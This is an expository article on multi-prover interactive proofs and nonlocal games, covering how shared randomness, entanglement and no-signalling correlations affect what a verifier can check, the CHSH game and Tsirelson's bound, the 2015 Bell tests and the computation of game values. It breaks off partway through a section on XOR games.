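# Correlated provers: how shared randomness, entanglement and no-signalling correlations change what multi-prover proofs can verify

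## Proofs from several provers who may not talk to each other

In a multi-prover interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power checks a claim by questioning two or more provers, who have unlimited computing power and try to make the verifier accept. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson, 1988) introduced the model and explained it with the example of two suspects who have rehearsed a joint alibi. An interrogator asks them unpredictable questions in separate rooms. To pass off an invented story, they must give matching answers even about details they never thought to settle, without hearing each other.

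Researchers first studied proofs with several provers for use in cryptography. They wanted zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. The general single-prover constructions at the time relied on an unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Using two provers who could not communicate removed the need for that assumption. In one proposed application, a bank customer carries two cards, and the bank machine keeps them from communicating while it checks the customer's identity. The researchers left open whether a verifier could also check more claims with two provers than with one. The answer turned out to depend on what the provers share before the questioning starts, which may be random numbers, a quantum state, or a stronger form of coordination.

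### Completeness and soundness

Interactive proofs grew out of ordinary written proofs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Suppose the claim is that a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. A list of colours, one per vertex, proves the claim, and anyone can check it edge by edge. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a checking procedure is complete, meaning that every true claim has a proof that passes, and sound, meaning that no false claim has one.

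In an interactive proof the verifier tosses coins and asks questions, so completeness and soundness become statements about probability. In Ben-Or and colleagues' definition, some provers can make the verifier accept a true claim with probability above 2/3, and no provers can make it accept a false claim with probability above 1/3. The two numbers are conventional, because the verifier can usually reduce the error by repeating the procedure. The difference between "some provers" and "no provers" matters much more, because completeness needs only one strategy that works, while soundness has to hold against every strategy the rules permit.

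A well-known example with one prover is proving that two graphs differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of vertices turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a verifier can check the claim by questioning the prover instead. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, sends it to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are the same graph under different labels, the shuffled copy gives no information about the verifier's choice, and any prover guesses right with probability 1/2. Repeating the test twenty times with fresh coin tosses brings the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million.

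With two provers, the verifier can check one prover's answers against the other's. Suppose the provers claim that the vertices of a graph can be divided into two sets with at least 90% of the edges running between them, and the verifier knows that if this is false, no division gets above 60%. In the test that Ji and colleagues set out, the verifier picks a random edge and sends each prover one of its two ends, chosen independently, so that half the time both provers receive the same vertex. Each prover replies with one bit that names a set. The verifier accepts if the provers received the same vertex and their bits agree, or if they received different vertices and their bits differ.

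If the claim is true, the provers agree on a good division in advance and answer from it. They never fail when they receive the same vertex, and they fail on at most 10% of the edges otherwise, so they pass with probability at least 0.95. Now suppose the claim is false. Each prover sees only one vertex, so its answers amount to a fixed list that assigns every vertex to a camp. Let *d* be the chance that the two lists disagree about a vertex, and *e* the chance that they put the two ends of an edge in the same camp. Each kind of check comes up half the time, so the provers fail with probability (*d* + *e*)/2. If one prover's list puts both ends of an edge in the same camp, then either the other list disagrees about the second end or the two lists together put the ends in the same camp. Each list therefore leaves at most a fraction *d* + *e* of the edges inside a camp. But when the claim is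 false, every list leaves at least 40% inside, so *d* + *e* is at least 0.4 and the provers pass with probability at most 0.8. (Ji and colleagues use a looser bound of 0.9, which is still below 0.95.) If the provers could compare questions, they would know whether they had the same vertex or opposite ends of an edge, and could pass every time on any graph.

The verifier handles only two vertex names and two bits, and doubling the number of vertices lengthens each name by one bit. It could therefore run the same test on a graph far too large for it to read, as long as a short description of the graph lets it pick edges at random.

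### The classes of problems

Complexity theorists measure the power of a proof system by the class of problems it can handle, where a problem is a family of yes-or-no questions with no limit on their size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. An example is deciding whether a logical formula of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*…" is true, when each variable can only be true or false. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as whether a given program stops within *N* steps, with *N* written in ordinary digits. Running the program for *N* steps settles the question, but *N* grows exponentially with its number of digits. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer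 can check in exponential time. An example is deciding whether a graph with exponentially many vertices, described by a small circuit, can be three-coloured.

The last two classes, RE and coRE, contain problems that no computer can solve. RE contains the problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm in finite time. The central example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Running the program confirms a "yes", but a program that has not stopped after a billion steps may still stop later. coRE contains the problems whose "no" answers some program can confirm in finite time, such as whether a given program runs for ever.

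PSPACE lies inside EXP and EXP inside NEXP. Researchers believe that PSPACE and NEXP differ, but nobody has proved it (Goldbring 2021, *The Connes Embedding Problem*). RE and coRE are both known to be strictly larger than NEXP, because each also contains problems that no program solves. Neither RE nor coRE contains the other.

With a single prover, a randomized polynomial-time verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, a 1990 theorem known as IP = PSPACE. As far as anyone knows, this requires both interaction and randomness. Goldbring notes that interaction without coin tosses gives only NP, since the verifier could read a transcript of the conversation instead, and that coin tosses probably don't let a polynomial-time computer solve any more problems on its own.

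### A proof as a family of games

Ben-Or and colleagues showed that two provers who share only randomness can prove whatever a larger number can. Later work reduced the conversation to a single round, with one question and one answer for each prover. Once the input *z* is fixed, such a proof is a game with the provers as players. *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (Ito, 2009) describes the translation. The verifier draws a random string, computes a pair of questions (*x*, *y*) from it and *z*, sends *x* to one player and *y* to the other, receives answers *a* and *b*, and applies a rule. The probability π(*x*, *y*) is the fraction of random strings that produce that pair. The rule *D*(*x*, *y*, *a*, *b*) equals 1 if the players win and 0 if they lose, or a fraction in between if the verdict also depends on the random string.

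A strategy, for its part, is a table *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*, *y*) of the probabilities with which the players give each pair of answers to each pair of questions. The value of the game is the best winning probability that strategies of a given kind reach or come arbitrarily close to:

$$\mathrm{val}(G)=\sup_{p}\ \sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\sum_{a,b}D(x,y,a,b)\,p(a,b\mid x,y)$$

The only thing in this formula that refers to the players' powers is the set of strategies *p* over which the supremum runs.

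A one-round proof for a problem is then an efficient procedure that turns every input *z* into a game *G<sub>z</sub>*. Completeness means that the game's value is high whenever the true answer for *z* is "yes", and soundness means that it is low whenever the true answer is "no". In the main theorem of Ji and colleagues, a "yes" gives a game of value 1 and a "no" gives a game of value at most 1/2. A computer that could tell these two kinds of game apart could answer the original question, so the harder the problems the proof system can verify, the harder it is to estimate the values of games. If the questions are 100 bits long, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> of them for each player. The verifier computes one entry of the game's table at a time and never needs to write the table down, but anyone who wants to calculate the value has to deal with the whole table.

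### What happens when the provers can do more

Players in separate rooms may be able to do better than shared random numbers permit if they share entanglement, a joint state of separated quantum systems. Entanglement lets them correlate their answers in new ways without sending each other anything. Physicists also study an even broader class of strategies as an outer limit. These strategies, called no-signalling, allow any correlation as long as no group's answers reveal anything about the other players' questions.

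Enlarging the set of strategies can raise the value of a game but never lower it. Ji and colleagues observe that the effect "cuts both ways", since the value can rise both in games for true claims and in games for false ones. A proof system works only while there is a gap between the two values, so stronger provers can make it either stronger or weaker.

The test with two camps shows how the gap can close. Suppose one player answers with a fair coin toss, and the other gives the same bit if they received the same vertex and the opposite bit if they received different ones. Each player's answer on its own is a random bit, so it reveals nothing about the other's question, and the strategy is no-signalling. It wins every time on every graph, so the verifier learns nothing from the test against no-signalling players, though the test is sound against players who share only random numbers.

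Stronger strategies can also create a gap between the winning probabilities for true and false claims. Ji and colleagues construct, for every computer program, a game that entangled players can win with certainty if the program halts and with probability at most 1/2 if it does not. Players with only shared randomness also win with probability at most 1/2 if the program never halts. If they could win with certainty for every program that halts, the same games would let a verifier check halting with ordinary provers. The halting problem would then lie in NEXP and a computer could solve it, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. So for some halting programs the honest players need entanglement to win with certainty, and the verifier can set tasks that they could not always complete without it.

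Extra correlation can help honest provers convince the verifier of true claims, which can only enlarge the class of problems it can check, but it can also help cheating provers convince it of false ones, which can only shrink the class. The verifier cannot tell honest provers from cheating ones, so the net effect depends on whether someone can design games in which the correlation helps honest provers more, and that is hard to predict. Cleve, Høyer, Toner and Watrous defined the class for entangled provers in 2004, and the first proof that a verifier can check as much with entangled provers as with classical ones came eight years later.

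Babai, Fortnow and Lund settled in 1990 which problems a verifier can check when the provers share only randomness. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013), in *How to Delegate Computations*, settled the same question for a verifier that must withstand every no-signalling strategy. The answer for entangled provers followed in 2020.

| What the provers may share | Class of problems the verifier can check | Who proved it |
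|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | NEXP | Babai, Fortnow and Lund |
| Quantum entanglement | RE | Ji and colleagues |
| Any no-signalling correlation | EXP | Kalai and colleagues |

No-signalling players can do everything that entangled players can, and entangled players can do everything that players with shared randomness can, so the provers grow stronger from each row to the next. The class of problems a verifier can check, however, grows from NEXP to a class that includes problems no computer can solve, then shrinks to EXP, which is no larger than NEXP and, most researchers believe, smaller. With no-signalling provers, a verifier can't get beyond EXP because a computer can find their best strategy in exponential time by solving an exponentially large but otherwise routine optimisation problem.

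The quantum row depends on which of two mathematical descriptions of separated quantum systems is used. In the one behind the RE result, each player has their own quantum system. In the other, the players measure a single shared system, and their measurements must commute, meaning that the order in which they are made does not matter. The commuting description permits at least as many strategies. Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, proved that it leads to coRE, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be confirmed, whereas RE is the class whose "yes" answers can be confirmed.

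The no-signalling row holds when the number of provers may grow polynomially with the length of the input. Ito showed that with only two provers the class is exactly PSPACE. *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (Holden and Kalai, 2019) extends the PSPACE upper bound to slowly growing numbers of provers, provided the verifier's chance of error is negligible. The class is also PSPACE if the provers can talk freely, because they then amount to a single prover, as Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026) remark in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*.

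## Local, quantum and no-signalling behaviour, shown on the CHSH game

Physicists call a strategy's table of answer probabilities, *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*, *y*), a behaviour, and each kind of player can produce some behaviours and not others. If each player has *m* possible questions and Δ answers, the table has *m*²Δ² entries. In the smallest case where the kinds of player can differ, each player has two questions and two answers. The table then has sixteen entries in four rows, one for each pair of questions, and each row adds up to 1.

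A behaviour leaves out how the players arrive at their answers. Two pairs of players with the same table win every game equally often, even if one pair tosses coins and the other measures atoms.

### The four sets of behaviours

Players who share only random numbers can produce exactly the behaviours of this form, which physicists call local and computer scientists call classical:

$$p(a,b\mid x,y)=\sum_{\lambda}q(\lambda)\,p_A(a\mid x,\lambda)\,p_B(b\mid y,\lambda)$$

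Here λ is everything the two players, Alice and Bob, agreed on or saw before the questions arrived, and *q*(λ) is the probability of each λ. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (Botteron, 2025) gives as examples a die that everyone can see and the tenth letter of the day's newspaper. For any given λ, Alice's answer depends only on *x* and Bob's only on *y*, so the probabilities of their answers multiply. The players gain nothing from private coins, because they can toss them in advance and include the results in λ. Every local behaviour is therefore a weighted average of deterministic ones, in which each player has a fixed answer to each question.

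Entangled players share a quantum state. This is a vector ψ of length 1 in the tensor product (⊗) of two spaces, one belonging to Alice and one to Bob. For each question *x*, Alice has a measurement, which consists of one matrix for each possible answer. These matrices have no negative eigenvalues and add up to the identity matrix, so the probabilities they give are never negative and add up to 1. Bob has matrices of the same kind for each *y*, and the behaviour is

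$$p(a,b\mid x,y)=\langle\psi|\,A_x^a\otimes B_y^b\,|\psi\rangle$$

Brunner, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013) note in *Bell nonlocality* that one can always take the matrices to be projections, if necessary by enlarging the spaces. The probability is then the squared length of the vector left after applying both projections to ψ. Some behaviours are limits of entangled ones in larger and larger spaces, although no finite space produces them exactly. Theorists usually include these limits in the entangled set. This changes no game's value, because the value already accounts for winning probabilities that players can approach but never reach.

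In a commuting-operator strategy, Alice and Bob measure one shared system, and each of her matrices must commute with each of his:

$$p(a,b\mid x,y)=\langle\psi|\,A_x^a\,B_y^b\,|\psi\rangle,\qquad A_x^aB_y^b=B_y^bA_x^a$$

This description is the natural one in relativistic quantum field theory. In finite dimensions it allows the same behaviours as the tensor product, but the theorem of Ji and colleagues implies that it allows more behaviours when the shared system may be infinite-dimensional.

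The no-signalling set drops quantum theory altogether. It contains every table in which each player's own answer probabilities stay the same whatever the other player is asked:

$$\sum_b p(a,b\mid x,y)=\sum_b p(a,b\mid x,y'),\qquad \sum_a p(a,b\mid x,y)=\sum_a p(a,b\mid x',y)$$

The left-hand equation holds for all *a*, *x*, *y* and *y'*. Each side of it is the overall probability that Alice answers *a* to question *x*, so the equation means that Bob's question has no effect on that probability. The right-hand equation does the same for Bob. Each of the four sets lies strictly inside the next:

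$$\text{local}\;\subsetneq\;\text{entangled}\;\subsetneq\;\text{commuting-operator}\;\subsetneq\;\text{no-signalling}$$

Entangled players can produce every local behaviour, because they can measure a shared state and use the outcomes as shared random numbers. Every entangled behaviour is also a commuting-operator behaviour, because measurements on two separate spaces give the same result in either order. Every commuting-operator behaviour is no-signalling, because Bob's matrices add up to the identity for every question he is asked. Summing the formula over *b* therefore leaves ⟨ψ|*A*|ψ⟩, which does not depend on *y*. The CHSH game shows that entangled players can do more than players with only shared randomness, and that no-signalling players can do more than any quantum players.

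### The CHSH game and its classical value

The game takes its name from Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published the inequality behind it in 1969. The verifier sends each player a random bit, *x* to Alice and *y* to Bob, and each replies with a bit. They win if

$$a\oplus b = x\wedge y$$

where ⊕ (XOR) gives 0 for equal bits and 1 for different ones, and ∧ (AND) gives 1 only if both bits are 1. In other words, the players must give equal answers unless both receive a 1, in which case they must give different answers. Neither of them can tell from their own question which case applies, except that a player who receives 0 knows the answers should match.

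A player with a fixed list of answers has four options: always answer 0, always answer 1, repeat the question, or give its opposite. The two players have sixteen combinations, and this table shows how many of the four question pairs each combination wins.

| | Bob always says 0 | Bob always says 1 | Bob repeats *y* | Bob says the opposite of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice always says 0** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
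| **Alice always says 1** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Alice repeats *x*** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Alice says the opposite of *x*** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No combination wins all four, for a reason that has nothing to do with the players' cleverness. Write *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> for Alice's answers to questions 0 and 1, and *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> for Bob's. Winning every time would require

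$$a_0\oplus b_0=0,\quad a_0\oplus b_1=0,\quad a_1\oplus b_0=0,\quad a_1\oplus b_1=1$$

If we XOR all four equations, every letter on the left appears twice and cancels, leaving 0, while the right-hand sides combine to 1. The players must therefore break an odd number of the equations, either one or three, so each combination wins at most 3/4 of the time. Shared randomness lets them switch between combinations from one round to the next, but their average still cannot exceed 3/4. The classical value of a single game is therefore 3/4. When the verifier asks many copies at once, classical players can do better than 3/4 per copy, with a long-run rate of about 0.809 according to *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026).

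### How entangled players reach 0.854

Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, set out a quantum strategy that beats 3/4. Each player holds one qubit, the simplest kind of quantum system, which has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. The joint state of the two qubits is

$$|\psi\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle+|11\rangle\big)$$

Each player can measure their own qubit at any angle θ. The measurement distinguishes the two perpendicular directions obtained by rotating |0⟩ and |1⟩ by θ, and returns 0 or 1. If Alice measures at angle α and Bob at angle β, the formula for entangled behaviours gives probability ½cos²(α − β) for the answers 0, 0 and the same for 1, 1. The players therefore agree with probability cos²(α − β), however far apart they are.

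Alice measures at 0 if she receives *x* = 0 and at π/4 (45°) if she receives *x* = 1. Bob measures at π/8 (22.5°) for *y* = 0 and at −π/8 for *y* = 1. For the three question pairs that call for equal answers, the two angles differ by 22.5°, and the players agree with probability cos²(22.5°), about 0.854. When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°. The players then agree with probability only about 0.146, and they need to disagree, so they again win with probability 0.854. Their chance of winning is the same on every question pair:

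$$\cos^2(\pi/8)=\frac{2+\sqrt2}{4}\approx 0.854$$

No pair of prepared lists could do this. Going from −22.5° (Bob) to 0° (Alice) to 22.5° (Bob) to 45° (Alice) takes three steps, and the answers at neighbouring angles disagree 14.6% of the time. If every angle had a predetermined answer, the answers at the two ends could disagree only when some pair of neighbours did, which happens at most 3 × 14.6% ≈ 44% of the time. The entangled players disagree at the ends 85.4% of the time. For small angles, their rate of disagreement grows roughly with the square of the angle, so tripling the angle much more than triples the rate.

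### Why entangled players cannot do better

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that 0.854 is the most that quantum players can reach. The proof is easier with the outcomes relabelled +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. Let *E<sub>xy</sub>* be the probability that the players agree on questions *x* and *y* minus the probability that they disagree, and let

$$S=E_{00}+E_{01}+E_{10}-E_{11}$$

The probability of winning the game is ½ + *S*/8, so a winning probability of 3/4 corresponds to *S* = 2. The original CHSH inequality is the bound *S* ≤ 2 for classical players. Winning every time would need *S* = 4.

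For quantum players, let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the projection for Alice's answer +1 to question 0 minus the projection for her answer −1, and define *A*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>0</sub> and *B*<sub>1</sub> in the same way. Each of these matrices squares to the identity, and each of Alice's commutes with each of Bob's. *S* is then the average, in the state ψ, of the matrix

$$\mathcal S=A_0(B_0+B_1)+A_1(B_0-B_1)$$

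Multiplying this matrix by itself makes most of the terms cancel:

$$\mathcal S^2=4-(A_0A_1-A_1A_0)(B_0B_1-B_1B_0)$$

None of the four matrices can lengthen a vector. Neither can the product *A*<sub>0</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>, so the difference in the first bracket can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2. The same is true of the second bracket, so 𝒮² stretches vectors by a factor of at most 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, and *S* is at most √8 = 2√2. Substituting *S* = 2√2 into ½ + *S*/8 gives exactly cos²(π/8). Brunner and colleagues credit this argument to Landau, who published it in 1987.

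If Alice's two measurements commute, the first bracket is zero and *S* cannot exceed 2. The same is true for Bob. So entanglement helps in this game only if each player's two measurements do not commute. The argument relies on Alice's matrices commuting with Bob's, not on the tensor product, so the bound also holds for commuting-operator players.

### A behaviour that always wins

In *Causality and Nonlocality as Axioms for Quantum Mechanics*, Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich asked why quantum correlations stop at 2√2 when the arithmetic would permit 4. A natural guess was that anything higher would allow messages faster than light. They showed that this guess is wrong by describing correlations that reach 4 and send no message. In the CHSH game the corresponding behaviour has become known as the Popescu–Rohrlich box, or PR box:

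| *x* | *y* | answers 0, 0 | answers 0, 1 | answers 1, 0 | answers 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Only winning answers have positive probability, so players with this box win every round. Alice answers 0 in the first two answer columns, and those entries add up to 1/2 in every row. Bob answers 0 in the first and third columns, and those entries also add up to 1/2 in every row. Each player's answer is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other is asked, so the box is no-signalling. This means the no-signalling value of the CHSH game is 1, which exceeds Tsirelson's bound, so no quantum system behaves like this box.

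The box always gives Bob the answer *a* ⊕ (*x* ∧ *y*), so when his question *y* is 1, he gets Alice's question *x* encrypted with her answer *a*. Since *a* is a random bit that he doesn't have, he can't learn anything about *x* from his answer. The pattern appears only when someone compares both players' answers, which requires an ordinary message that travels no faster than light.

Two classical players cannot imitate the box, however much computing power they have, because they would need fixed lists that win all four question pairs, and the XOR argument shows that no such lists exist. A single player who knew both questions could reproduce any behaviour using random numbers, as Brunner and colleagues point out. The separated players fail because neither knows the other's one-bit question, and they could win every time if one of them could send that bit to the other.

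### Correlation, shared randomness, entanglement and communication

Two players' answers are correlated if, in the table of probabilities, learning one answer changes the odds of the other for some pair of questions. Players can produce correlation with shared randomness or entanglement that they bring to the game. Communication is information that passes from one player to the other after the questions arrive.

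Alice's and Bob's answers can be correlated without any communication during the game. If they agree on one coin toss beforehand and both announce the result, their answers always match. Uncorrelated answers can also require communication. Suppose Alice always answers 0 and Bob always answers with Alice's question. For any given pair of questions, both answers are certain, so learning one tells you nothing new about the other. But Bob's answer changes with Alice's question, which breaks the no-signalling condition, so some information must have reached him.

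Entanglement can produce correlations that shared randomness cannot, but it does not let the players communicate. If entangled players both measure at the same angle, their answers always match and each answer is a fair coin toss, exactly as if they had used a shared coin. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in 1935 that such perfect agreement shows the outcomes were settled in advance. That explanation works for matching angles alone, but it fails when the players choose between several angles, as in the CHSH game, where answers prepared in advance win with probability at most 3/4 and entangled players can win with probability about 0.854. In that entangled strategy, if Alice measures at angle α and Bob at angle β, Alice answers 0 with probability ½cos²(α − β) + ½sin²(α − β). This equals 1/2 whatever angle Bob chooses, so Alice's answer gives her no information about his choice.

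If separated players win the CHSH game more than 3/4 of the time, over enough rounds to rule out luck, the verifier can conclude that they share more than random numbers. If quantum theory is right, they must share entanglement. The verifier can conclude this without knowing how the players' devices work, a property that physicists call device independence.

### The shapes of the sets

A behaviour with sixteen entries is a point in sixteen-dimensional space. Each of the four rows must add up to 1, which leaves twelve independent numbers. The no-signalling conditions remove four more, because Alice's probability of answering 0 to each of her two questions must not depend on Bob's question, and Bob's must not depend on Alice's. *Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling* (2026) explains that the local and no-signalling sets are eight-dimensional shapes inside that twelve-dimensional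 space.

All the sets are convex, meaning that the average of any two behaviours in a set is also in it, because players can always toss a shared coin to decide which of two strategies to follow. The local set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners and flat faces, like a cube. Its sixteen corners are the sixteen combinations in the table of deterministic strategies. Of its 24 faces, sixteen correspond to the requirement that no probability is negative, and the other eight are versions of the CHSH inequality with the questions or answers relabelled.

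The no-signalling set is also a polytope, and its only faces are the sixteen that keep probabilities from going negative. Its corners are the same sixteen deterministic behaviours plus eight new ones, the PR box and its relabelled versions. Each of these eight boxes lies beyond exactly one of the eight CHSH faces of the local polytope.

The quantum set lies between the two and has a curved boundary, so no finite list of corners or flat faces describes it. A flat slice makes the difference visible. Take a relabelled version of *S*,

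$$S'=-E_{00}+E_{01}+E_{10}+E_{11}$$

and plot each behaviour as a point with coordinates *S* and *S'*. The local behaviours fill a square whose sides run from −2 to 2. The entangled behaviours fill a disc of radius 2√2 that passes through the square's four corners. The no-signalling behaviours fill a larger square, turned by 45°, with its corners at distance 4 from the centre and its sides touching the disc. The PR box sits at the corner with *S* = 4 and *S'* = 0, and Tsirelson's bound is the point of the disc directly below it.

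For a game this small, the entangled and commuting-operator sets are the same once limits are included. The game's rule fixes a direction, and the best strategy of each kind is the point of its set furthest in that direction. The classical set is a polytope whose corners are the sixteen deterministic strategies. At least one corner of a polytope always reaches the maximum, so checking those sixteen was enough to find the classical value.

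### The Bell tests of 2015

In 1964 John Bell proved that no theory in which answers are prepared in advance and no influence travels faster than light can reproduce all the predictions of quantum theory. Experiments that check this by playing the CHSH game or a similar game are called Bell tests. Stuart Freedman and John Clauser observed the first violation of the classical limit in 1972, but for decades every experiment had a loophole, meaning some way that classical devices could have produced the results.

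The loopholes correspond closely to ways provers could break a verifier's rules. In the locality loophole, the devices are close enough for a signal to carry one device's question to the other before the other answers. In the detection loophole, devices sometimes fail to answer and the experimenters discard those rounds. Classical players could then win every round that is kept. They would agree in advance on a random guess at Alice's question. Alice would answer 0 if the guess was right and stay silent otherwise, while Bob would always answer with the guess AND his own question. On average, Alice would be silent in half the rounds. In the freedom-of-choice loophole, the devices can predict the questions.

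Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed the locality and detection loopholes together for the first time. They entangled single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart in Delft, and chose each question and finished each measurement within the 4.27 microseconds that light needs to cover that distance. A third station, roughly midway between the diamonds, registered which attempts had entangled the electrons, and the team counted exactly those attempts. Information about the chosen questions could not have reached the station in time to affect the selection. In 245 rounds over 220 hours they found *S* = 2.42 ± 0.20, a win rate of about 80%. Devices with only shared randomness would have done at least as well with probability at most 0.039, so the result was suggestive but far from overwhelming.

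Within three months, two experiments with pairs of photons gave much stronger statistical evidence. They used a related inequality that counts a missed photon as an answer, so they discarded no trials. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015), in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, measured photons about 58 metres apart beneath the Hofburg palace in Vienna for just under an hour. They calculated that classical devices would produce such a result with probability at most 3.74 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015), in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, ran their experiment at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and calculated a probability of 2.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> after allowing for some predictability in the random choices.

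The experiments confirm that separated devices can beat the classical limit in practice. A verifier can stop two provers from talking by keeping them far apart and timing their replies, but these results mean the verifier cannot assume that the provers are limited to shared random numbers. Shalm and colleagues add that nobody can ever completely rule out that the devices had advance information about the questions, because the random number generators that choose the questions share a common past.

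## Computing the best cheating probability in each model

A verifier can rely on a game only if it knows the game's value. For a game written out in full, with *m* questions and Δ answers for each player, the difficulty of computing the value depends on what the players share. The value is easiest to compute for no-signalling players, even though they are the strongest. It is hard to compute for players with only shared randomness, and no program can compute it for every game with entangled players.

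### Shared randomness: searching through lists of answers

If the players share only random numbers, it is enough to check deterministic strategies. With *m* questions and Δ possible answers to each, a player has Δ<sup>*m*</sup> possible lists of answers. A program can go through Alice's lists and find Bob's best reply to each. Finding his reply is easy because his answer to one question doesn't affect how he does on the others. With 50 questions and two answers, Alice has 2<sup>50</sup> lists, about 10<sup>15</sup>, and each extra question doubles that number.

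There is almost certainly no fast method for computing the classical value of every game exactly. The problem of colouring a graph with three colours can be turned into a game. The verifier sends out the ends of a random edge as in the test with two camps, and the players must name the same colour for the same vertex and different colours for different vertices. If the graph has a proper colouring, they can win every time. If it has none, the players lose on at least one question pair however they assign colours to vertices, so on a graph with *E* edges the value is at most 1 − 1/(4*E*). Computing classical values exactly is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

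The colouring game only shows that precise estimates of the value are hard to find, because the gap between its two cases shrinks as the graph grows. The PCP theorem, which grew out of the work on multi-prover proofs, shows that approximating the classical value to within some constant factor is also NP-hard, because any problem in NP can be turned into games whose value is either 1 or below a constant smaller than 1, however large the input. Qin and Yao (2021), in *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable*, cite an even stronger result for games with three or more players who answer with one bit each, where winning depends only on the XOR of the answers. For these games it is NP-hard to guarantee noticeably more than half the best winning probability, and players who toss coins already win half the time.

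### No-signalling players: a linear program

A linear program asks for the largest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to conditions that are themselves linear equations or inequalities. Computers can solve one in time polynomial in its size. The no-signalling value of a game has exactly this form, as Ito sets out. The variables are the entries *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*, *y*) of the players' table, together with each player's own answer probabilities, *p<sub>A</sub>*(*a* | *x*) and *p<sub>B</sub>*(*b* | *y*):

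$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\sum_{a,b}D(x,y,a,b)\,p(a,b\mid x,y)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_b p(a,b\mid x,y)=p_A(a\mid x)\quad\text{for all }a,x,y\\
& \sum_a p(a,b\mid x,y)=p_B(b\mid y)\quad\text{for all }b,x,y\\
& \sum_{a,b}p(a,b\mid x,y)=1\quad\text{for all }x,y\\
& p(a,b\mid x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{for all }a,b,x,y
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two conditions are the no-signalling conditions, since *p<sub>A</sub>* does not depend on *y* and *p<sub>B</sub>* does not depend on *x*. The program has *m*²Δ² + 2*m*Δ variables. One could also write the classical value as a linear program, with one variable for the weight of each deterministic strategy, but it would need Δ<sup>2*m*</sup> variables.

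For the CHSH game the program has 24 variables and 20 equations. The objective is a quarter of the sum of the eight winning entries, so it can reach 1 only if all eight losing entries are zero. Let *t* be the probability that Alice answers 0 to question 0. The question pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) allow only equal answers. The first two therefore force Bob to answer 0 to each of his questions with probability *t*, and (1, 0) then forces Alice to answer 0 to her question 1 with probability *t*. For (1, 1) the answers must differ, so exactly one player answers 0. Each player does so with probability *t*, so 2*t* = 1 and *t* = 1/2. The only solution with value 1 is therefore the PR box.

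Ito also found a method that many processors can run at once. He replaced the equals signs in the two no-signalling conditions with "at most", while still requiring each player's own probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves the optimum unchanged, because any probability left over for a pair of questions can go to further answer pairs without lowering the score. Programs of this type have a fast parallel algorithm, whose running time grows with the logarithm of the game's size and with the accuracy required. Ito used this speed to show that two no-signalling provers can prove nothing beyond PSPACE.

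### XOR games: replacing answers with vectors

For entangled players, the best-understood games are those with one-bit answers in which winning depends only on whether the two answers are equal. These are called XOR games, and CHSH is one of them. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the value that *a* ⊕ *b* must take, and let *E<sub>xy</sub>* again be the probability that the players agree minus the probability that they disagree. Their chance of winning is

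$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\,(-1)^{f(x,y)}\,E_{xy}$$

Tsirelson showed that entangled players can produce a set of numbers *E<sub>xy</sub>* exactly when there are vectors *u<sub>x</sub>* and *v<sub>y</sub>* of length 1, with real coordinates, such that *E<sub>xy</sub>* = *u<sub>x</sub>* · *v<sub>y</sub>*. One direction follows from the matrices in the proof of his bound. Each of Alice's matrices *A<sub>x</sub>* squares to the identity, so *A<sub>x</sub>*ψ has length 1, and so does *B<sub>y</sub>*ψ. The inner product of these two vectors is *E<sub>xy</sub>*. (The vectors may have complex coordinates, but listing the real and imaginary parts separately makes them real.)

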